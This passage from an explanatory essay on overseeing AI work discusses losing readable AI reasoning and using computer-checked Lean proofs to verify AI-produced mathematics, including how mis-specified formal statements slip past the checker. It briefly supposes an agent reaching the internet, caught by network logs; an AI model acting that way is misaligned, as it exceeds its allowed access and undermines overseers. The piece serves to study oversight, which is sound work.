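The loss of readable reasoning matters less where actions leave clear evidence. A network log still records that an agent has reached the internet, whatever the agent wrote beforehand. A statistician could also still find the bad adjustment in the code for the engineers' analysis. But the engineers would lose any remarks in which the system expressed doubt about the adjustment, and those may have been the only evidence they could understand.

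### Mathematical proofs that a computer can check

In some fields, overseers can have work checked without reading it or the reasoning behind it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. They include a claimed proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. OpenAI said the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, The Next Web reported.

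Someone proving a theorem in Lean first writes a formal statement of it. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step of the proof follows from the rules of logic and from results already established. If the kernel accepts the proof, it makes no difference whether the person who wrote it was careless or dishonest. People can leave gaps in a proof or add their own assumptions, but Lean can list both, so even someone who knows no mathematics can look for them.

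The kernel can't tell whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove a fact about the natural numbers below 5, and writes the condition as

n − 5 < 0

Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0. No natural number satisfies the condition, and a claim about every member of an empty set is automatically true. Lean would therefore accept a proof that every n satisfying the condition equals 100.

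A reviewer could catch this mistake by asking for one number that satisfies the condition. Other mistakes take more knowledge to find, such as a definition that leaves out the difficult cases, so that the formal theorem is true but much weaker than the one in the manuscript.

The engineers could have the same problem with their trial if they obtained a formal proof that their code correctly calculates the difference in stroke rates between treated and untreated patients with the same blood pressure at six months. The proof would be valid, and the difference would be zero. But the engineers wanted to know how many strokes the drug prevented among all patients, which is 30 per thousand. They would have to understand why the two quantities differ to notice the mismatch.

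Formal proof greatly reduces experts' work. If a mathematician needed 20 hours to check an ordinary proof and one hour to compare a formal statement with the claim in the manuscript, reviewing 722 results would take 14,440 hours without formal proofs and 722 hours with them. Reviewers can save more time when a statement uses definitions from Lean's shared library, which other mathematicians have already examined. They still need to know the field well enough to judge whether the formal statement is the right one and whether the result is new.
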